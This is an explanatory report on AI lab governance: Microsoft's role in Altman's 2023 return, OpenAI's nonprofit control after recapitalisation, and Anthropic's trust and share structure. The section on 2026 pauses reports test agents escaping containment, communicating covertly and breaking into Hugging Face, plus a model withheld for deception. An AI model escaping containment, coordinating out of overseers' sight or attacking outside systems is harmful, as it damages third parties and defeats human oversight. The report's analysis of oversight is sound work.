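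A group under Altman at Microsoft might not have had to start from nothing, because Microsoft's contracts gave it a licence to use OpenAI's technology and sell products based on it, and the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. OpenAI relied on a single supplier of computing power at the time, as its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later acknowledged. In a podcast interview, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". At the trial, he said he had been talking about the technology. If OpenAI collapsed, he testified, "It all just doesn't disappear", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

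Microsoft also had a right that narrowed the board's options. Under the 2019 investment agreement, "major decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total at the time, which gave it an effective veto. The board did not need Microsoft's consent to dismiss the chief executive, but it would probably have needed it for the merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed over the weekend.

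Microsoft influenced the settlement as well as the pressure for one, as we would expect if its support was decisive. On Tuesday, Altman, Nadella, Scott and Smith exchanged messages about who should sit on the new board. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, according to Wired's trial report, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google's cloud business, and to the venture capitalist Bing Gordon, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them, GeekWire reported. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Larry Summers have so much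 say over Altman's future, but Altman accepted Summers and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it".

Microsoft would also have lost a lot if OpenAI had collapsed. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's own board projected a return of $92 billion on the investment, and Nadella spoke of "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He said in his deposition that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but was better than watching them go to competitors. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, pointed out that absorbing OpenAI's workforce would have looked to competition regulators like a kind of merger. GeekWire's account of the messages doesn't suggest that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and Microsoft didn't need to, because it could survive a break with OpenAI's board better than the board could.

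The other investors were in a weaker position than Microsoft. If Altman and the staff moved there, those investors would be left "holding the bag", as Fortune (2023) put it. They considered a lawsuit, but they had invested on the understanding that OpenAI's charter came before their returns, so it is doubtful they would have won. They needed Altman to return to OpenAI itself. That may be why Thrive led the effort to restore him, while Nadella, according to The Irish Times, said only that he would not oppose it and that Microsoft would benefit either way.

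Elon Musk claims that Microsoft helped engineer a "coup" against the directors. According to California Insider, Nadella responds that he offered jobs because employees were already planning to quit en masse. Scott's email supports Nadella's account that the threats to quit came first. Microsoft's offer then made those threats easier to believe.

### Why a job offer can turn a few signatures into hundreds

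Mass resignation threats are hard to organise. Everyone who wants the outcome benefits if the threat succeeds, whether or not they signed, but only signatories bear the risk if it fails. That risk falls as more people sign, because management can single out ten employees but has nobody to replace 700. Many employees might therefore be willing to sign once enough others have, but too few may sign first.

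The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2, the riot would stop at one person, although the two crowds are almost identical.

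The same reasoning applies to a letter. The table lists ten invented employees and how many signatures each needs to see before signing. A guaranteed job elsewhere lowers everyone's threshold by one, except for Ana, who would sign first anyway, and Jo, who refuses to sign at all.

| Invented employee | Threshold without a job offer | Threshold with a job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 |
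| Cy | 2 | 1 |
| Dee | 4 | 3 |
| Eli | 4 | 3 |
| Fay | 5 | 4 |
| Gus | 6 | 5 |
| Hal | 7 | 6 |
| Ivy | 8 | 7 |
| Jo | never | never |

Without the offer, Ana signs, then Ben, then Cy. Dee and Eli each need four signatures but see only three, so signing stops there. With the offer, Ana and Ben sign at once and Cy follows. Three signatures are now enough for Dee and Eli, who bring the total to five, and the rest sign in turn until the letter has nine names. In general, let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. The list grows while F(x) is greater than x and stops at the first x where F(x) equals x. It stops at 3 without the offer and at 9 with it.

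In this example, the letter reaches nine signatures without anyone coming to like the chief executive more. It would reach nine even if the offer lowered only Dee's threshold, from four to three. An outside observer who saw nine names out of ten could easily overestimate how strongly the staff felt.

Microsoft's offer made dismissal less harmful to OpenAI's employees. It also gave them all the same place to go, so researchers who wanted to keep working together could expect to do so. Senior employees' signatures probably had more influence than others. Murati signed first, and Sutskever's signature showed employees that even one of the directors responsible had changed his mind. The list grew from about 500 names to more than 700 on the Monday. People may have been waiting for others to sign, or they may just have been waking up and reading their messages.

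Microsoft's offer was not a guarantee. Wccftech reported that it was only verbal, that one employee doubted Microsoft would pay for lost equity, and that another said nobody wanted to work there. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate suggests that it was prepared to match the equity, but employees had nothing binding. The offer was enough for them to sign a letter saying that they "may choose to resign", but almost all of them would have needed stronger assurance to actually resign.

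Employees also had options other than Microsoft. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined his company. On Monday morning Murati urged Nadella to make a statement supporting the team so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Many researchers could still have left without Microsoft's offer, but they would have been more likely to end up at different companies.

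### The directors' own mistakes

The case against the board is that, by saying so little, it left everyone else to decide what the dismissal meant. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from directors about their reasons and concluded that OpenAI was "amateur city". He thought a director should have contacted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, beforehand. The directors told Murati of their decision only the night before, which gave her less than a day to prepare to run the company. According to Toner's testimony, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision.

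At the trial Sutskever also blamed "legal advice that wasn't very good". Specialists interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause than poor lawyers. That seems right, because even with better legal advice the directors would not have known how the staff would react.

The lack of explanation doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because even the people who knew most about the complaints didn't stand by the decision. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and Sutskever had written the memo, yet both signed the letter. They signed because they thought the company was about to fall apart, not because they had concluded that the complaints were false. An explanation would have helped most with employees further from the events, who had no evidence to weigh against the risk to their jobs, equity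 and work.

The directors' mistakes explain how fast opposition spread, but it was so hard to resist because the staff might leave. Investors could complain, sue or withhold money, but none of those things would have left the company without staff by the end of the week. Microsoft's offer made a mass departure more likely and more damaging to the nonprofit's mission, while the share sale gave employees a reason to take part. The settlement's mixed terms fit this explanation, because the directors still had the votes and Altman's side had to make concessions in return for them.

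### Were the employees an independent lever?

There is a good case that Altman and the investors prevailed through the employees. Altman discussed the letter with Murati before it went to the board, and a venture capital firm reportedly helped to draft it. Bloomberg reported that investors had drawn up a list of possible directors that included Bret Taylor, whom the letter also proposed. The staff's money depended on Thrive, and their new jobs depended on Microsoft. The messages show that Altman consulted Microsoft's executives about candidates for the new board, but the employees who had signed the letter had no comparable part in vetting them.

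But investors couldn't have produced the threat alone. Some employees had said they would resign before Microsoft announced anything, and Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, signed because she distrusted Microsoft, so she was hardly acting for it. The employees had their own leverage and used it for various reasons, and people with better access to the negotiations then used that leverage to negotiate terms.

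Employees would have been much less likely to force the opposite result, the removal of a chief executive whom investors supported. The chief executive would have worked to stop the letter, and senior managers would have risked their positions by signing first. Investors would have had good reason to complete the share sale with the existing leader in place, so employees who walked out would have endangered their own payout. Microsoft would not have set up a subsidiary for people trying to oust its preferred partner. In the model, these differences would have raised nearly every threshold.

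An earlier dispute at OpenAI supports the same conclusion, although the evidence is thin. According to Sutskever's memo, Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. Amodei eventually left, while Altman and Brockman stayed. Sutskever admitted he didn't know the exact conditions Amodei had set.

Staff opposed to a chief executive would need either a rival employer willing to hire them as a group or specialists among them so hard to replace that investors feared losing them. A sympathetic board would also help. Complaints from two senior employees, Sutskever and Murati, helped remove Altman for five days because four directors were willing to act on them.

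### What else could the board have done?

The directors could have published some of their evidence. One suitable example appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey. According to that account, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Employees and Microsoft could have checked a claim like that themselves, and it concerned the kind of information the board needed. Publishing all of Sutskever's memo would have been riskier, because he had not verified much of it and the screenshots would have exposed Murati as a source. A few well-documented examples might have made the early signatories hesitate and given others a respectable reason to wait, though they would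 have done little to sway someone with millions of dollars at stake.

Securing Murati's support first would probably have helped more. The directors needed her to agree to stay and to tell staff that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. If she had refused, they would have learned before the vote how weak their position was. With her on the board's side, the letter would have lost its first signature, and Nadella would have lost his main contact inside the company. But each additional person who knew of the plan made it more likely that Altman would hear of it in time to stop it. The board could also have lined up an outside successor in advance, but an outsider would have had less standing with the researchers than Murati, as Emmett Shear's few days in the job suggest.

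Giving Microsoft more warning would have been risky. Nadella might have valued an orderly handover and a promise that the partnership would continue, but he might equally have called Altman. Briefing Microsoft in detail immediately after the vote would have been safer, and the directors could have done it without giving anything up.

The directors might also have waited a few weeks for the share sale to close. Employees would then have had their money and less reason to panic, although they could also have better afforded to resign. More seriously, the buyers would have paid a price based on an $86 billion valuation while the directors were secretly planning to dismiss the chief executive, and they might well have accused OpenAI of misleading them. The directors could also have lost their majority while they waited, since Altman and Sutskever had recently discussed whether Toner should leave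 the board.

A smaller first step looks more promising. Four directors could have voted to put Altman on leave while an outside law firm investigated, and the same majority could probably have added experienced directors before making a final decision. Staff would have found it harder to rally against an inquiry than against a dismissal for which the board gave no examples, and Thrive might have delayed its purchase instead of abandoning it. Altman would still have had time to organise his supporters, but the board would have been defending an inquiry, which is roughly what it ended up with on Tuesday after losing three of its members.

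Finally, the directors could have kept refusing and let employees decide individually whether to resign. The doubts about Microsoft's offer suggest that fewer than 700 would have left. But the first to leave would probably have included Altman, Brockman and some of the leading researchers, with Microsoft's money and computing power behind them. The nonprofit would have kept full authority over whatever remained. Whether that was worth it depended on how dangerous the directors thought Altman was in charge of OpenAI, compared with running a similar laboratory that they could not oversee.

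## How much control does OpenAI's nonprofit have now?

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had full legal control of OpenAI's business. The nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in 2025, now has narrower powers. It appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can block a model on safety grounds, but the company's own board runs the business. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on that board, so how far the nonprofit can restrain management depends heavily on who they are. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also take OpenAI to court if it breaks the promises it made to them in October 2025.

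### The plan to give up control

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates, points out that this would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers.

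Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the conversion in October 2024, when news of it came out. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, who ran his own investigation. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers still disputed the critics' case, telling Bonta in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

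The two attorneys general appear to have changed the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to their "engagement and prompting". The department has reason to claim credit, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states.

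OpenAI may also have kept part of the nonprofit's power to protect itself from a takeover. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Managers who fear a bidder benefit when only the nonprofit can appoint directors. But the safety terms that OpenAI later accepted would not keep a bidder out, so those terms probably came from the attorneys general.

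### What the nonprofit kept and what it lost

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, turning its for-profit business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome.

| | Before the change | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit | The company's board | The company's board |
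| Nonprofit's power over the company's directors | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Sole right to appoint, shared right to remove |
| Safety decisions | Mission before profit | Mission balanced against profit, at best | Mission only |
| Special right to govern artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

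The nonprofit has lost the right to govern artificial general intelligence, which could matter a great deal. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover such a system, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it. Now the nonprofit can object only by using its safety powers or replacing directors.

It is harder to say whether the nonprofit gained financially. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which makes it one of the richest charities in the world. But it gave up its claim to all profits above the cap, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the cap or how many extra shares the nonprofit would receive under the warrant. The warrant pays out if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Since 26% was worth $130 billion, the whole company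 was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution.

Only the nonprofit holds Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors. The company cannot issue more of these shares, change its stated mission or sell itself without the nonprofit's written approval. Other investors can remove directors by a two-thirds shareholder vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements. If the nonprofit voted its 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to back it. If new share issues cut the nonprofit's stake to 15%, that figure would fall to about 78%.

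These rights are strong on paper, but the two boards have mostly the same members. When the recapitalisation closed, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board. If the nonprofit's directors wanted to remove the company's board for neglecting the mission, most of them would have to vote to remove themselves.

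### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorneys General Jennings of Delaware and Bonta of California could have gone to court to oppose the recapitalisation, but agreed not to in return for commitments from OpenAI. Delaware published its conditions in a statement, and Bonta and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which contains largely similar terms.

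The most important commitment is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests, on safety and security issues. Suppose a finished model would earn $1 billion a month, but tests leave some doubt about whether it could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's directors would have to decide whether to release it without considering stockholders' interest in that revenue, which the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh.

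Directors could still give weight to money by arguing that it serves the mission. A director might say that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead, and a court would struggle to tell whether the argument was sincere or commercial. OpenAI also has not published how it interprets "safety and security", and the rule does not expressly extend to lobbying. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the nonprofit's safety committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

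OpenAI also agreed to use the principles in its charter, in which it promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

Only the attorneys general have a clear right to enforce these terms. The California agreement applies only to Bonta's office and OpenAI, and it ends only if both agree in writing. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Senior company people must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a cut in its own rights.

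Bonta must be notified of these changes but cannot veto them. If he objected to one, he would have three weeks to persuade the nonprofit to drop it or ask a judge to intervene. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a transaction, but not to review a disputed model release, where his office would probably need technical help most. In principle, either attorney general could act if the nonprofit's directors allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But the attorney general would first have to learn of it, and the public might be using the model long before a court ruled.

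### A donor's lawsuit compared with a regulator's review

In Musk v. Altman, Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. He claimed the defendants had turned a charity into a business that made insiders rich. OpenAI responded by pointing to the value of the nonprofit's stake, which is far greater than what its donors gave.

That is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the charity ended up with nothing. But whether it got a fair price depends on the value of the control and above-cap profits it gave up, not on the size of the original donations. And a large endowment doesn't make up for lost control if the mission is to keep a technology safe.

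The verdict of 18 May 2026 was that Musk had sued too late. It did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had breached any duty to the charity or whether the nonprofit had been treated fairly. It also did not settle the question that matters most for the present structure, which is how independent a nonprofit board must be of the business it controls.

The case shows why a charity regulator can be a stronger check than a donor. Jennings and Bonta reviewed the plan before OpenAI carried it out, could demand confidential documents, and won changes without a trial, whereas Musk asked a jury to judge decisions OpenAI had already carried out. Musk also led a competing AI company, so OpenAI could question his motives. Employees are closer to the facts than a donor or regulator, but unlike an attorney general, they can be dismissed by OpenAI and have equity that gives them a reason to want the share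 price to rise.

But attorneys general have other interests. The California agreement opens with several paragraphs on the jobs, investment and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first commitment is to keep both organisations' headquarters there. A company that can move elsewhere has some leverage over the state that regulates it. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported that experts and advocates think the for-profit company could end up "calling the shots" in numerous ways despite the agreement.

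### The Safety and Security Committee

Within the nonprofit, the Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over AI models. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, it had four members, according to The Decoder: Kolter, who chaired it; Adam D'Angelo, the only remaining director of those who dismissed Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. It still had four in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) carried an interview with Kolter. He said its remit went beyond existential risks to "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health.

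OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling severe risks, gives the committee oversight of management's decisions about a model's safeguards. Under the attorneys general's terms, the committee can also demand more safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, so it doesn't have to prove that management broke a rule.

OpenAI also had to give the committee what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The precise scope of this right is not public because it depends on two documents OpenAI has not released, a contract between the nonprofit and the company and a September 2024 board resolution. To keep the committee informed, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors, including anything they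 get about safety.

Musk's lawsuit produced the best evidence of how the committee has used its authority. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data before its final review had ended up causing a delay on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

The delays show that the committee has used its power and does not approve everything. Kolter did not give the details needed to judge how strong the committee is, such as which models were delayed and for how long. Management's lack of pushback might mean that it accepts the committee's authority, but it might equally mean that the committee has never asked for a delay that would have done the company much harm.

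### The break-in and the pauses of 2026

The hardest test of the nonprofit's control so far was a security incident rather than a release. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from what OpenAI has published. Around 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and restarted the tests three days later. It realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

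The committee could not use its clearest power, halting a release, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. It also oversees model development, so it could presumably have demanded better containment, but only if someone had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this weakness for a superior who relies on subordinates for information, and it is worse for a group of part-time directors. After the incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

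In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any AI development in response to safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. The statement describes new monitoring, stricter isolation of risky work and a hold on the company's largest planned training run, but does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted that training run on 28 August.

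A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI has since described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with new rules requiring a model to pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and from there to release. It remains unclear whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

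OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier ones (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quoted the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson credited OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that no private company should be the one to make it.

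These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept delays for safety, but much weaker evidence of nonprofit control, because management may have made all of them on its own. Even an unused veto can influence managers, since they have reason to withdraw a model they expect the committee to reject. But bad publicity, fear of regulators and the staff's own worries could have produced the same caution.

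### Would this board overrule management?

The nonprofit is arguably in a better position than it was in 2023. It kept the right to choose the company's directors, which OpenAI had planned to end. Its safety committee can veto a single model without anyone having to dismiss a popular chief executive or start a fight over the whole company. Employees would find it harder to organise a mass resignation over a three-week delay than over the removal of their boss. Two attorneys general now expect the nonprofit's directors to do their job, which gives a hesitant director a reason to speak up.

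The nonprofit is also far richer, and it can draw on the company's resources as well as its own endowment. Under the California agreement, the company must provide, free of charge, the research, technology and staff that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

So far the nonprofit appears to have made little use of this for oversight. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own. Since the agreement lets its board insist on oversight staff, the shortage seems to reflect the directors' choice more than a lack of authority.

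Pessimists about the nonprofit's control point to that kind of choice. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. That goes too far, given the events of 2023 and Kolter's later testimony about delays. But three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and he helped choose their replacements. The new directors know what happened, and they also have a $200 billion stake to protect. A public fight with management could destroy much of its value.

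Recent appointments give mixed evidence about the nonprofit's control. By September 2026 two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer, which may make it awkward for them to oppose management. On 9 September Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on keeping AI under human control, announced he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

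A board that wanted only agreeable directors would be unlikely to pick someone willing to publish such views. But Christiano has only one vote, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify, not by his presence. His appointment might also fulfil a promise that was almost due. The attorneys general gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano did not say whether he would also join the company's board. California's text requires a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in 2025, while Delaware's requires only that there be two.

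On this evidence, the nonprofit can probably delay a particular model, and has done so. It is much less likely to replace the company's directors or chief executive, because most of its own members would have to turn against a company board they also sit on, and they would face the same pressures that defeated their predecessors. Its control over what the company trains and how fast is somewhere in between. The committee has some authority over those decisions, but it needs early information and people with the time to study it.

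OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which could weaken the nonprofit further. The nonprofit would keep its right to appoint directors for as long as it held its Class N shares, but selling new stock would shrink its 26% stake and make it easier for investors to remove a director they thought too cautious. The nonprofit's own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contractual powers would continue after a listing.

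## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and shareholders?

Anthropic gives a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose four of its seven directors, and the founders cannot simply vote those four out. But the trustees cannot give the company orders. To stop something the chief executive wants to do, they need directors who will vote against him. If they have to appoint new directors, the founders and employees together may be able to block the appointments.

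Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Most of what outsiders know about its current structure comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October.

### The trustees

Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest against profit, but stockholders normally elect them and could vote out a board that put the mission first. Anthropic created the trust to deal with this. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors, as the company's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the increases depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised.

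The trust has five seats, reserved for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Four were filled in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the appointment of Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. Half the trustees had served for less than six months when the company listed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had introduced as an expert in law and international affairs, was no longer a trustee.

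The founders helped pick the first trustees. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the founders have no announced role in choosing new ones. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that having the founders help choose the original trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

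### Class T, Class F and the seven board seats

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and only Class A is on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
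| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |

Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much other stock Anthropic issues. It elects the three directors the trust does not choose and decides ordinary shareholder proposals. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to stockholders.

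The founders own much less of the company than they control. By Lichtenberg's account, each has about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and the seven together hold roughly 10%. *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, in The Next Web, earlier put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest for any founder taking a company public in recent decades. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they will keep their say over the Class F share when they do.

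A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the share. If there is no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so a proposal that won 60% of the Class A vote would win 60% overall. Outside shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, but the trust will run it once enough of them have left. At that point the board will also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This slows a hostile takeover, because a bidder cannot replace every director at one annual meeting.

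While the Class F share exists, the founders and the trust each have board seats that the other cannot fill. Even with their 50.1%, the founders cannot remove the trust's four directors without cause, because a Delaware rule protects directors elected by a particular class. The trust has no vote on the founders' three directors.

### The employees' vote

The Class E shares complicate this division. The board's nominating committee can reportedly reject the trust's choice or removal of a "designated" director and send the question to an employee vote. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them.

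The rule could matter a great deal even if it covered only one of the trust's seats, because the trust's majority is four to three. If the committee and the employees can keep the trustees' candidate out of that seat, the trustees can count on only three votes, the same number as the founders.

The committee that can challenge the trust's choices isn't neutral. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is Anthropic's president, a co-founder, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister.

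There is a reasonable case for giving employees the last word. They know more than the trustees about Anthropic's models, and probably about whether its managers can be trusted. They could side with either the trustees or the founders. An employee vote also gives the company some protection against a handful of trustees who misjudge a situation or come under someone else's influence.

The weakness of having employees vote on directors is that, unlike the trustees, they have a financial interest. Class E shares pay nothing, but Anthropic's staff also receive ordinary equity, so electing a director who would halt a lucrative product could make them poorer. They would also be voting on their own managers' preferred candidate. A secret ballot would reduce the pressure to conform, but it would not remove their financial interest.

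### How the trust could lose its powers

By October 2026 Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), instead used the company's charter as it stood shortly before the listing. Under that charter, Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. Nothing in the charter let shareholders override the trust, so loops inferred that any means of dismantling it must be in the trust agreement.

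Anthropic has described a "failsafe" under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, regards this as a "kill switch" held by investors. Anthropic defends the provision on the grounds that the trust is an experiment, and that problems with it would be hard to correct if only the trustees could change it.

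The seriousness of the threat depends on the threshold and on whose votes count. Suppose the threshold is 85% of all votes, a reported figure, and the Class F share counts towards it. Outside investors could then never reach it alone, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote, some of which they hold themselves. On these assumptions, the listing took the kill switch away from investors acting alone and gave the founders a veto over its use. If the threshold applied only to Class A shares, investors would still have the kill switch.

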